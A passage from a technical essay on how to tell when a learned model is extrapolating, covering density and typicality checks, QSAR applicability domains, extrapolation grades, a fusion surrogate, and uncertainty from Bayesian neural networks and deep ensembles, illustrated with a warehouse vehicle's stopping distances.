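
In high dimensions, the point of highest density can be far from almost all of the data. In a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, each coordinate follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the centre, but when d is large, a point drawn from the distribution is almost never near it. The point's distance from the centre is almost always within a constant of √d, however large d becomes. *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes* (2022) uses this standard result.

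With d = 100, nearly all samples lie at a distance between 8 and 12 from the centre. The density at the centre is e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times the density at distance 10, but the region near the centre has very little volume. The volume of a thin shell at radius r grows as r⁹⁹, and density multiplied by volume peaks near r = 10. The chance of drawing a sample within 5 of the centre is less than 1 in 10¹³.

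In practice, an input can have a high probability density and still be unlike the training data. Suppose a vehicle has 100 independent sensors and its software replaces a missing reading with that sensor's average. If every sensor fails at once, the network receives the input with the highest density, although nothing in its training data resembles it. A rule that flags only low density will accept this input. A *typicality* check flags densities that are either too low or too high compared with those of training data. It can still miss unusual inputs. For example, if one sensor reads 10 standard deviations from its average and the other 99 read exactly their averages, the input's distance from the average is 10, which is typical of training data.

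Density also depends on the choice of variable. If training speeds are evenly spread in metres per second, the density is the same at 0.5 as at 3.0. If the developer instead uses squared speed, which is proportional to the energy the brakes must absorb, the density is six times higher at 0.5 metres per second than at 3.0. A fixed threshold could then exclude the fastest stops when the variable is squared speed but keep them when it is speed. The empty corner stays empty with either variable, so density is safer for finding holes than for fine comparisons between well-covered places.

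### What a region drawn on inputs misses

All of these rules use only the inputs, so they would give the same answer if the vehicle's tyres had worn smooth. A stop at 1.0 m/s on a floor of wetness 0.1 would still be deep inside the region, but the vehicle would need more room than the network predicts. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* distinguishes *covariate shift*, where the distribution of inputs P(X) changes, from *concept shift*, where the relation between input and output P(Y | X) changes. A region drawn on X can detect some covariate shift but no concept shift.

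Sometimes the developer can make a change in how the vehicle behaves show up as an unfamiliar input. If the vehicle measures tyre wear and the region of inputs covered by the training data includes it as a variable, worn tyres will register as unfamiliar. If nobody measures the cause, the only way to discover the change is to compare predicted stopping distances with real ones.

The covered region also doesn't show how often the vehicle visits each part of it. Suppose 30 of the 300,000 held-out stops lie in a thin strip next to the gap, and the network predicted all 30 correctly. With so few stops, the 95% upper limit on the error rate in the strip is about 10%, compared with the earlier 1 in 100,000 for the whole set. This hardly matters while the vehicle rarely enters the strip. But suppose a new driving policy takes wet corners faster, and 20 of the 100 stops in a shift now fall in the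 strip. Every stop is still inside the covered region, but the best lower bound on the chance that the model is right throughout the shift drops to about 14%.

A policy that somebody has optimised against the model may well do this. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2024) studies the same problem in mathematical optimisation, where a solver searches for the best decision according to a learned function. The solver can settle on a point far from the data, where the function wrongly predicts a good result. The usual remedy is a *validity domain*, an extra constraint that keeps the solver near the data. The box and hull are the simplest versions, and others use an enlarged hull or an outlier detector. Zhu and Burer build the hull from inputs and outputs together. For the vehicle, the combination of speed, wetness and predicted stopping distance would have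 to be a weighted average of combinations from real stops. In their tests, the error at the solver's chosen point was usually smaller with this hull than with the older domains. The hull would not detect worn tyres, because its outputs also come from the training period.

### Choosing a region that can carry a bound

The developer should start by defining the region with every variable that noticeably changes the stopping distance and that the vehicle can measure before braking, even if the network doesn't use it. Irrelevant variables should be left out, because each one spreads the same data over more dimensions and makes ordinary stops look far apart.

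When the inputs are a few physical quantities, it makes sense to define the covered region in terms of those quantities. Raw pixels are unsuitable for camera images, so the usual choice is the network's internal features. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) supports this choice with an example in which points inside the hull of the training inputs are correctly treated as extrapolation in feature space. But the features come from the network whose reliability is in doubt. If training has made it insensitive to a thin film of oil, clean and oily floors will have the same features, and no region in feature space can separate them.

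Two-dimensional plots are a poor guide to coverage in either space. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to plot the corners of an eight-dimensional cube in two dimensions. No corner lies in the hull of the others, but in the plots many appeared to lie among them.

Even a well-chosen region consists mostly of gaps between data points, and an error bound has to cover those gaps too. To show by counting alone, with 95% confidence, that the error rate in one small cell of the region is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 held-out stops in that cell without an error, and the whole held-out set is only enough for ten cells. Dividing the region more finely requires an assumption about how the error behaves between data points.

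The usual assumption is smoothness. Let e(x) be the size of the network's error at x, and suppose the error cannot change by more than L per unit of distance. L is then a *Lipschitz constant* of the error, and for any training point xᵢ

e(x) ≤ e(xᵢ) + L · ‖x − xᵢ‖

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) uses this to define a trusted domain for a learned model of a robot's motion. The error in the domain is at most the largest training error plus L times the greatest distance from any point in the domain to the nearest data point. In a one-dimensional example, an L of about 0.19 gives an error bound of about 0.19 over the interval from −1 to 2.

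Suppose the vehicle network's average stopping distance is within 2 cm of the truth at every training point, and L is 50 cm per unit of rescaled distance. (Single stops vary at random, so the developer would have to estimate these errors from groups of similar stops.) If every input in the covered region is within 0.01 of a training stop, the error there is at most 2.5 cm. The same formula gives a bound of 4 cm for the stop at 2.6 m/s in the gap and 8 cm for the one at 2.8 m/s.

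Those last two figures provide very little assurance, because L has to hold in the gap as well. If the wheels start to slide at 2.7 m/s on a wet floor, the error could jump, and no estimate of L from the existing data would show it. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) limits the trusted domain to balls of a fixed radius around the data. This reduces the risk, but L must still be valid inside the balls. Smoothness can fail even where data are dense. Grasselli and colleagues discuss "activity cliffs" in chemistry, where two molecules with nearly the same structure have very different properties.

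Physics can sometimes give a better bound than a general assumption of smoothness, but the developer has to check whether it is an upper or a lower limit. It seems safe to assume that stopping distance never gets shorter as speed or wetness rises. Under that assumption, an upper limit at 2.6 m/s and wetness 0.35 would have to come from stops at least as fast on floors at least as wet, and all such stops are in the missing corner. The data therefore supply only a lower limit on the stopping distance, while avoiding a barrier requires an upper one.

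Until somebody tests stops from above 2.5 m/s at wetness between 0.3 and 0.4, the developer can defend only the region the data fill, which is speeds from 0.5 to 2.5 m/s at any wetness up to 0.4, and up to 3.0 m/s at wetness up to 0.3. Even that region excludes any strips with too few held-out stops to support a bound. A stronger law that assumes constant friction would let the developer extrapolate to those untested conditions. Stopping distance would then grow with the square of the speed, so a stop from 2.8 m/s would take about 25% more room than one from 2.5 m/s on the same floor, and the data include stops at 2.5 m/s and wetness 0.35. But friction on a wet floor may fall as speed rises, and the missing data would have shown whether it does.

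## How chemists and engineers state where an empirical model applies

Chemists have been drawing regions of this kind for regulators for more than twenty years. A *quantitative structure–activity relationship*, or QSAR, is a model that predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity to fish, from its molecular structure. The model's inputs are *descriptors*, numbers computed from the structure, such as molecular weight. Developers fit the model to chemicals tested in laboratories, then apply it to untested ones. A prediction can be used in place of a laboratory test, so a wrong one can let a harmful substance get past regulators.

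### What regulators ask for

In November 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five conditions for using these models in regulation. Under the *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), a model should have a clearly defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of its accuracy and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. The principles did not specify how to define the domain.

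OECD guidance (2007) described a model's *applicability domain* as the range of chemical structures and responses in which the model predicts with a given reliability. One of its examples is a model of the narcotic effect of alcohols, fitted to ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol. Pentanol is inside the domain because it belongs to the same family and its weight lies between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol is lighter than anything in the data and octanol is heavier, so both are outside.

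This care is needed because even regular families have exceptions. In one series of aldehydes, molecules with more than ten carbon atoms act on the organism by a different mechanism, and the fitted relation no longer holds. Acrolein, the first member of another series, is far more toxic than the rest of that series would suggest. The guidance therefore recommends defining the domain by mechanism as well as by descriptor values. For the warehouse vehicle, the equivalent change of mechanism would be the wheels starting to slide.

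The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) tells regulators what to do with a single prediction:

- **Clearly outside the domain.** The assessor should normally not consider the prediction any further. An exception needs a valid justification, for example that nobody can test the substance but the assessor still needs a number.
- **Near the edge, or hard to place.** A separate check of the prediction's reliability decides whether the assessor can use it.
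- **Inside.** The prediction still has to pass the reliability check.

In the reliability check, the assessor checks how well the model predicts the properties of similar substances that laboratories have tested, preferably ones outside the training set. The assessor also asks whether the substance falls in a sparse part of the training data, whether its known mechanism fits the prediction, and whether other models agree. The assessor rates the uncertainty of each item as low, medium or high. A reliable prediction can still be useless for the decision. If a legal limit on solubility is 0.10 mg/L and a model predicts 0.09 mg/L with high uncertainty, the assessor cannot tell which side of the limit the substance is on.

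Not all developers have followed the third principle. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* examined models that predict disruption of the thyroid hormone system and found that 32 of them, about 37%, had no explicit domain.

### Leverage and the other boundary rules

The simplest rule is the range of each descriptor. It has the weakness already seen with the vehicle, that it ignores unfamiliar combinations. The traditional refinement is *leverage*, a relative of the Mahalanobis distance:

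h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

X is a table with one row for each training compound, containing a 1 followed by the descriptors, and x is the same list for the new compound. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, on a class of fluorinated chemicals, treats a compound as outside the domain if h is above

h* = 3(p + 1)/n

where p is the number of descriptors and n the number of training compounds. It also requires every descriptor to lie within its training range. With 200 compounds and 4 descriptors, h* is 3 × 5/200 = 0.075. The leverages of the training compounds always add up to p + 1, which is 5 here, so their average is 0.025 and the warning value is three times the average.

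If a linear model has the correct form and each measurement has random error with standard deviation σ, the prediction error for a new compound with leverage h has standard deviation σ√(1 + h). At the warning value, h = 0.075, that is only about 4% more than σ. Chemists worry instead that the linear form stops being correct, and leverage doesn't measure that. The OECD's 2007 guidance similarly notes that a compound with low leverage can still be outside the domain because it contains a toxic group that no training compound had.

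Like the Mahalanobis distance, leverage would not detect the gap in the vehicle's data. With two inputs and 100,000 training stops, the warning value is 9 in 100,000. The two example stops in the gap have leverages of about 6 and 5 in 100,000, so both pass.

A *Williams plot* shows each compound as a point, with its leverage on the horizontal axis and its standardised prediction error on the vertical axis. The OECD guidance shows one for a model of toxicity to the fathead minnow, a small fish, fitted to 86 chemicals with a single descriptor. The warning value for leverage is 3 × 2/86, or 0.07, and six training chemicals and two of the eight test chemicals exceed it. Developers can use the plot to find training chemicals that pull the fitted line towards themselves. For an untested chemical, the plot shows only the leverage, because nobody knows the error yet.

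Newer models often use similarity to the nearest training compounds instead. Software lists the structural fragments in each molecule, and the *Tanimoto coefficient*, which runs from 0 to 1, is the number of fragments two molecules share divided by the number that appear in either. Two molecules can score 0.8 with one list of fragments and much less with another, so a threshold means little unless the developer also states the list. *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain* (Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues, 2013) uses a distance threshold that varies with how densely the training compounds are packed nearby.

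Developers can also estimate the density of the training data by placing a small bell curve on every training compound and adding up the curves. They then exclude new compounds where the total is too low.

These rules can give very different answers. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) applied them to models that predict how strongly chemicals accumulate in living organisms. The results below are for a model with five descriptors and 378 training compounds, tested on 108 other compounds. Errors are in powers of ten, so an increase of 1 means the prediction is off by ten times as much.

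| Rule | Compounds excluded, of 108 | Extra error of excluded compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Range of each descriptor | 2 | 1.80 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the centre | 5 | 0.16 |
| Distance to the five nearest training compounds | 11 | 0.94 |
| Convex hull | 31 | 0.37 |
| Density | 46 | 0.37 |

The range rule excluded only two predictions, both very bad. The density rule improved the accuracy of the remaining predictions the most, but it excluded 43% of the compounds. The nearest-neighbour rule looks like the best compromise here, though one test set is limited evidence. The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of rule. With ordinary distance from the centre of the data, five common ways of setting the threshold excluded from 1 to 36 of the same 108 compounds.

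### Does error grow with distance?

On average, predictions get worse as compounds become less similar to the training data. *An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* tested a model that predicts how strongly compounds block thrombin, a blood-clotting enzyme. It sorted 1,038 test compounds, whose core structures did not occur in the training data, into four equal groups by similarity to the nearest training compound. The model explained 26% of the variation in activity in the least similar group, and 49%, 73% and 75% in the progressively more similar groups. For the 76 compounds outside the model's stated domain, the figure was about zero, so guessing the average activity would have done as well.

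*ToxLens* (2026) found a weaker trend across a panel of toxicity tests. Its model's score for ranking toxic molecules above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.77 for the quarter of molecules least similar to the training data to 0.86 for the most similar quarter. The predicted probabilities also became more accurate. But the trend varied widely between tests. The score rose from 0.71 to 0.96 for one oestrogen-receptor test but hardly changed for the Ames test, which detects mutations in bacteria.

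Sometimes a molecule's distance from the training data barely helps identify unreliable predictions. *Predicting Micropollutant Removal in Wastewater Treatment Based on Molecular Structure* ranked molecules by similarity to their nearest training molecule and discarded the least similar ones step by step. Discarding 75% of the molecules reduced the typical error only from 0.67 to 0.60.

How well distance from the training data predicts a model's errors depends partly on how that distance is measured. *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory* (2026) ranked the same predictions by distance to the nearest training molecule, using several ways of describing a molecule. A description based on physics and three-dimensional shape identified bad predictions better than the other chemical descriptions in five of seven tasks. A developer therefore has to test whether a distance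 measure predicts the errors of their particular model, even if it worked for another model.

### The objection about single compounds

These results support a common criticism of applicability domains, that users can infer little about the error for any one compound from whether it is inside the domain. In the 2012 comparison, several rules excluded compounds that the model predicted well. For a second model, the Mahalanobis rule excluded six compounds from the same test set, and these had smaller errors than the rest. *ToxLens* describes its result as an association across the whole panel and warns against using it as a rule for individual molecules.

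The OECD had already acknowledged in its 2007 guidance that a prediction inside the domain can be wrong and one outside it can be right, so it treated the domain as an aid to expert judgement. To address this problem, the 2023 framework adds the check on similar tested substances, which measures the model's accuracy close to the compound in question. This works well where such substances exist, but they often don't where the training data are sparse.

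Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026) argue in *Explicit applicability domain calculations* that a separate domain is useful even when each prediction has an uncertainty estimate, though some chemists have argued that a good estimate makes the domain unnecessary. The leading methods for estimating uncertainty in QSAR work less well for compounds from a different distribution than the fitting or calibration data, and an explicit domain can help users tell when the estimates are less reliable. They support checking the domain first, then using the uncertainty estimate to decide whether the prediction is precise enough to act on.

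The criticism matters less for a safety guarantee than for a toxicologist judging one substance. To bound harm over many stops, it is enough to have an error rate for the region as a whole, without identifying which stops will go wrong, provided the vehicle visits each part of the region about as often in use as in testing. Excluding a stop that the network would have predicted well only makes the vehicle less useful, while including one that it predicts badly weakens the bound. But we can estimate how often the network predicts badly by testing it on held-out stops inside the region.

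### Potentials that call for a new calculation

Materials scientists have a stronger remedy for inputs outside a model's domain. A *learned interatomic potential* uses the positions of a group of atoms to predict their energy and the forces on them. It is trained on quantum-mechanical calculations that are accurate but far too slow for long simulations. The simulation moves the atoms a little according to the predicted forces, then feeds the new positions back into the potential. The potential serves as a learned world model, and the simulation can drift into arrangements unlike any in the training data.

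In 2017 Evgeny Podryabinkin and Alexander Shapeev introduced an *extrapolation grade* that detects this without knowing the right answer. Their method suits potentials in which the energy is a weighted sum of m features of the atoms' arrangement:

1. From the training data, select m arrangements whose feature vectors are as different from one another as possible. Formally, they maximise the absolute value of the determinant of the matrix that has these vectors as its rows.
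2. Write the feature vector of a new arrangement as a combination of the selected ones, with coefficients c₁ to c_m.
3. The grade γ is the largest coefficient in absolute value.

If γ is at most 1, the potential is interpolating in this sense. If γ is larger, swapping the new arrangement into the selected set would multiply the determinant by γ. The software typically saves an arrangement when γ passes about 2 and stops the simulation when γ passes about 10. It then runs the quantum calculation on the saved arrangements, adds the results to the training data, refits the potential and restarts the simulation.

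For example, the straight line y = a + bx has features 1 and x. If the training inputs run from 0 to 1, the method selects the two end points, and the coefficients for a new input are 1 − x and x. The grade is 0.5 at x = 0.5 and 3 at x = 3. But the grade at 0.5 would be the same with no data between the end points. That is right for a straight line, which two points determine completely, but it would be wrong for a flexible neural network, whose predictions in that gap could be almost anything. Leverage has the same limitation because both measure how well the data determine the parameters of a model whose form the developer has already accepted.

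The grade also does not bound the error in the forces. It works well in practice largely because a false alarm wastes only some computing time, so researchers can set the threshold low.

### A fusion model and a machine without data

In fusion research, the reference calculation is usually too slow for controlling the plasma. A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped device that holds hot plasma with magnetic fields. Stretching the plasma vertically makes it unstable, so it drifts up or down towards the wall, and the control system needs a value for how fast the drift grows. A physics code takes about three minutes to compute this growth rate for one state of the plasma. Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, trained a neural network to imitate the code, and the network computes the rate in 35 milliseconds.

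The data included 10,162 plasma states recorded on Alcator C-Mod, a tokamak at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. SPARC, a planned machine with stronger shaping, has not produced any experimental data, so the data also included 8,734 simulated scenarios. The network's average error in growth rate was 5.4 per second on held-out C-Mod cases and 12.7 per second on simulated SPARC cases. The growth rates ranged from 5 to 1,200 per second. Both errors were measured against the physics code's results, and nobody has yet compared the network with SPARC itself.

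The team measured uncertainty as the spread of predictions from five copies of the network, each trained from a different random start. The spread grew with Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean that both rank the cases identically). Error also tended to rise with the spread, averaging 3.1 per second in the quarter of test cases with the smallest spread and 18.3 in the quarter with the largest. Some of that difference may arise because the spread separates C-Mod cases from the harder SPARC ones.

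The intervals were less dependable than the ranking:

| Test cases | 90% intervals that held the code's answer | 95% intervals that held it |
|---|---|---|
| C-Mod | 89.2% | 94.1% |
| SPARC | 86.8% | 92.3% |
| SPARC, most stretched or highest-pressure plasmas | 81.4% | 88.7% |

In the last row, which the paper calls the extrapolation region, the 95% intervals failed 11.3% of the time, more than twice as often as they should. The region was probably not entirely new to the network, because the team drew its training and test cases from the same types of scenario and does not report holding this region out. The intervals might fail more often on plasmas absent from the training data.

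In a separate test closer to that situation, Kumar and colleagues trained the network on C-Mod alone and applied it to SPARC cases whose main summary numbers, such as current and shape, overlapped with C-Mod's. Its average error was 18.7 per second, compared with 8.1 for the network trained on both machines. A domain defined by those summary numbers would have accepted many of these cases, because the numbers do not reflect the differences in walls and coils. The spread did better, but it flagged only 67% of the cases as unfamiliar.

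The team also used the network as an alarm for growth rates above 100 per second. It missed 5.8% of such cases on SPARC, and 11% of those misses had a low uncertainty score, so the network missed about 1 dangerous case in 160 without any warning. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the network cannot be the only safety barrier. They suggest using it directly when the spread is small, adding monitoring when it is moderate, and switching to cautious control or an independent monitor when it is large. The physics code can help only when there is time to run it, and many control systems must act within 50 to 100 milliseconds.

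### What carries over to neural world models

The regulators' practices are the easiest to apply to world models. A world model should come with a written domain, its developer should refuse predictions outside that domain by default, and someone should test the model's accuracy near the cases that matter. Under the OECD's framework, assessors should also consider any limitations that developers list in addition to the domain. For the vehicle, these might include worn tyres, oil on the floor and unusual loads, since speed and wetness cannot reveal any of them. Regulators who cannot get a test may accept a number from outside the domain as the best available, but this rule should not carry over, because a guarantee needs a bound.

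The mathematical tools depend on a short list of meaningful inputs. Chemists often have a handful of descriptors that decades of work have linked to toxicity, and the vehicle example similarly has speed and wetness. A world model that predicts camera images has no such list. The fusion test also shows that even experts' summary numbers can leave out important information. *Intriguing Usage of Applicability Domain* (2021) tried to extend the chemists' approach to machine learning in general, as a defence against inputs that an attacker designs to fool a model.

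These fields' greatest advantage is a reference they can consult. A materials scientist can stop the simulation, run a quantum calculation, and continue with a larger domain. The vehicle's developer can do something similar, but more slowly. The vehicle brakes early whenever it meets an unfamiliar combination, and staff later reproduce that combination on an empty stretch of floor. For a world model of a hospital's patients or a national economy, the only reference may be the event itself, in which case the domain can grow only as fast as safe experience accumulates.

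## Measuring epistemic uncertainty with Bayesian networks and ensembles

A region drawn around the training data only sorts inputs into covered and uncovered. A developer would often prefer a number for each input that is higher when the network was trained on less data like it, so that the vehicle could slow down more on less familiar floors. The two standard ways to get such a number are Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles. A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set of weights. A *deep ensemble* is several networks trained on the same data from different random initial weights.

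Bayesian networks and ensembles both rely on many different networks being able to fit the same training data about equally well. Those networks should agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement can serve as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The weak point is the assumption that they will disagree where the data don't determine the answer.

### Bayesian neural networks

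Ordinary training produces one set of weights, w. The Bayesian version starts from a *prior* p(w), which gives the probability of each set of weights before anyone looks at the data. (This prior over a network's weights is not the same thing as a neural prior such as `wetness_net`.) A common choice is an independent bell curve around zero for every weight. The training data D turn the prior into a *posterior*:

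p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

A set of weights has a high posterior probability if it predicts the recorded stops well and was not too implausible to begin with. To predict the outcome y* for a new input x*, the method averages over all possible weights:

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, w) · p(w | D) dw

For the vehicle, each version of `stopping_net` that fits the 100,000 recorded stops gives its own distribution of stopping distances. The average of these distributions is wide where the versions differ.

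Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size, because w has thousands or millions of dimensions. Developers use approximations instead.

| Approximation | Cost | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Many passes over the full data set for each sample of weights | Very little, if it runs long enough |
| Variational inference | A special training run with about twice as many parameters | Usually covers one cluster of good weights and ignores links between weights |
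| Laplace approximation | Low, with no retraining | Covers one cluster and assumes that it has the shape of a bell curve |
| Dropout at prediction time | Several runs of one network per prediction | The spread depends on a dropout rate that may have nothing to do with the data |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws sets of weights from the posterior. It gives the weights a momentum, moves them using the posterior's gradient, and then accepts or rejects the result. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* treats it as the gold standard for checking methods that need less compute. Faster versions use a random subset of the data at each step, which introduces a bias.

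*Variational inference* replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w), usually an independent bell curve for each weight. Training adjusts q to minimise

KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) − E_q[log p(D | w)]

where KL measures how far q has moved from the prior and the second term rewards a good fit to the data.

The *Laplace approximation* centers a Gaussian (bell curve) on the weights of a trained network. The Gaussian is narrower in directions where a small change in the weights would do more to worsen the fit to the data. Its covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of −log p(w | D) at the trained weights.

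*Dropout* is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units in the network. Some developers leave it on when making predictions, run the network many times and treat the variation in its outputs as uncertainty. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) doubted that this is Bayesian, because any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, and a dropout rate not tuned on that data does not.

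The distortions can matter even when the usual scores look fine. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* trained small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points, after removing all training points from a square in the centre. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the networks clearly separated uncertainty caused by class overlap from uncertainty caused by missing data. With variational inference, they wrongly classified the uncertainty in the empty square as aleatoric, meaning that more data could not reduce it. Yet the two methods had almost the same Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, at 0.047 and 0.049. A developer who made that mistake with the vehicle's missing corner would attribute the uncertainty about stopping distances there to random scatter and see no reason to run more tests.

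### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues wanted something simpler than a Bayesian network. Their recipe for predicting a quantity such as a stopping distance has four steps:

1. Give the network two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x).
2. Train it to minimise ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / 2σ²(x), averaged over the training examples. The second term punishes a network for large errors with a small predicted variance, and the first stops it from predicting a huge variance everywhere.
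3. Train five such networks on all the data, each with its own random starting weights and its own random order of examples.
4. Average the five predicted distributions.

They also suggested an optional step of training on inputs slightly altered to raise the loss. Giving each network a different random resample of the data made the results worse. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks usually do better with more data.

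The predicted variance in step 1 is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, and an ensemble needs it. A common shortcut is to train the networks to predict only a mean and treat the spread of their predictions as the total uncertainty. In a small test on 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³, this did worse than also learning the variance.

### Splitting the variance

The variance of the averaged distribution has two parts. For M networks,

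total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the predicted means. The first part is the average predicted variance, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variance of the predicted means, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. The formula works equally well for sets of weights drawn from a Bayesian network's posterior.

Suppose the vehicle's developer trains five networks and uses each one to make predictions for three stops. The first two are on a floor with wetness 0.1, and the third is in the missing corner, at 2.8 m/s and wetness 0.35.

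| Stop | Five predicted means (m) | Average (m) | Variance of the means (m²) | Average predicted variance (m²) | Total standard deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.50, 1.52, 1.49, 1.51, 1.48 | 1.50 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 4.5 m/s | 5.9, 7.1, 6.2, 7.6, 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.372 | 0.0225 | 0.63 |
| Corner | 3.10, 3.11, 3.09, 3.10, 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.00004 | 0.0064 | 0.08 |

At 2 m/s there are plenty of training data, and nearly all the uncertainty is ordinary scatter between stops. At 4.5 m/s, far above the fastest training stop, the method works as intended, with epistemic uncertainty making up 94% of the total variance. If friction stays constant, the true distance is about 7.6 m, which is 0.9 m more than the average prediction but only about 1.4 total standard deviations away.

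The wheels slide in the corner, so the true distance is 4.0 m. The error is again 0.9 m, but now it is 11 standard deviations. The five networks agree more closely there than at 2 m/s. If the barrier is 3.5 m away, a verifier using this ensemble would calculate a collision probability of about 3 in 10 million, but the vehicle would hit the barrier.

The results may differ because the data constrain the networks more in one region than in the other. Beyond the fastest stops, no data constrain the networks' curves, so small differences in slope at 3.0 m/s grow into large differences in prediction at 4.5 m/s. The corner is small and has dense data along two sides. Those data fix the level and slope of the predictions at the edge, and all five networks continue smoothly from there, so their predictions stay close. The five FourCastNet models trained without strong storms likewise agreed on wrong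 forecasts.

Five networks also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the predicted means at 4.5 m/s came from a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for its standard deviation would be about 0.4 m to 2.0 m.

When the output is a class instead of a distance, developers usually replace variance with *entropy*, which is 0 for a certain prediction and, for two classes, 1 bit for an even chance. The split becomes

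H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + mutual information

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part. The mutual information is the epistemic part, and measures how much we would expect to learn about the correct weights by observing the outcome.

Suppose another ensemble predicts whether the wheels will skid. If all five networks give a probability of 50%, the total entropy is 1 bit, the average entropy is also 1 bit, and the mutual information is zero. If two networks give 2%, two give 98% and one gives 50%, the average prediction is still 50% and the total entropy is still 1 bit. But the average entropy falls to 0.31 bits, which leaves 0.69 bits of mutual information. More data could resolve the uncertainty in the second case but probably not in the first.

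The split is mathematically exact, but the labels on its two parts are an interpretation. The second part does not include mistakes that all the networks share.

### What an ensemble's disagreement measures

Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble approximates Bayesian inference. On one view, each random start leads to a different cluster of good weights, so the five networks are high-quality samples from the posterior. An ensemble could then approximate the posterior better than variational inference, which usually covers a single cluster. But the training doesn't ensure that networks land in each cluster in proportion to its posterior probability. *Repulsive ensembles* are meant to correct this by adding a loss term that pushes the networks' predictions apart.

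Lakshminarayanan and colleagues preferred to see ensembles as a way of combining models rather than as Bayesian averaging. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true, and with enough data it settles on the best one. An ensemble combines its models into a more flexible one, which can help when none of the candidates is true. The researchers also warned that even exact Bayesian averaging is not guaranteed to be robust when the model is wrong about a new domain.

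Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, gave an explanation that doesn't use a prior. They started from the *bootstrap*, which repeats training on many randomly reweighted versions of the data and measures how much the predictions vary. They proved that, for a correctly specified model with enough data, this variation gives the same mutual information as Bayesian inference. They then split it into two parts, one caused by the choice of data and the other by random starts and shuffling. A deep ensemble should capture only the second part.

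| Task | Part from the data, relative to the part from random training | Ensemble's estimate, relative to the part from random training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| AG News (news articles) | 0.42 | 0.88 |

Randomness in training was the larger source of uncertainty in all four tasks, and the ensembles captured most of it. Jain and Bates therefore suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data would.

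That is poor advice for the vehicle's corner. Every reweighted version of the 100,000 stops has the same gap, so the bootstrap cannot reveal what the missing stops would have shown. The proof also assumes that the model family contains the truth and that the data identify the right parameters. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. Their result explains why ensembles work well on familiar inputs, but does not extend to a region where the wheels behave differently.

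In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) questioned whether disagreement between an ensemble's networks adds any information about unfamiliar inputs beyond each network's own uncertainty. They tested 13 ensembles of image classifiers on familiar images and on shifted ones, such as photographs from another source or images with artificial blur. The networks disagreed more on the shifted images, but each network was also less certain of its own answers there. For familiar and shifted images with the same average single-network uncertainty, disagreement was nearly identical. The remaining differences were a few percentage points or not statistically significant. A single larger network also matched an ensemble's accuracy and improved on much the same images.

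The tests covered classification, where a network's probabilities already reflect some of its uncertainty. At 4.5 m/s, each of the vehicle's networks predicts a small variance, and only the disagreement between them reveals the problem. Still, the finding undermines the idea that disagreement is an independent signal that appears whenever an input is new.

For some kinds of network, disagreement between ensemble members hardly works as a warning. A *graph neural network* processes data made up of connected points, such as road networks or molecules, by repeatedly mixing information between neighbouring points. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested ensembles of these networks on eight data sets and found that the members made almost the same predictions everywhere, which they call *epistemic collapse*.

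Their clearest case is estimating traffic speeds at some points on a road network from measurements at others. The score below is the negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident errors, so lower is better.

| Method | Score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Same average and spread everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
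| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

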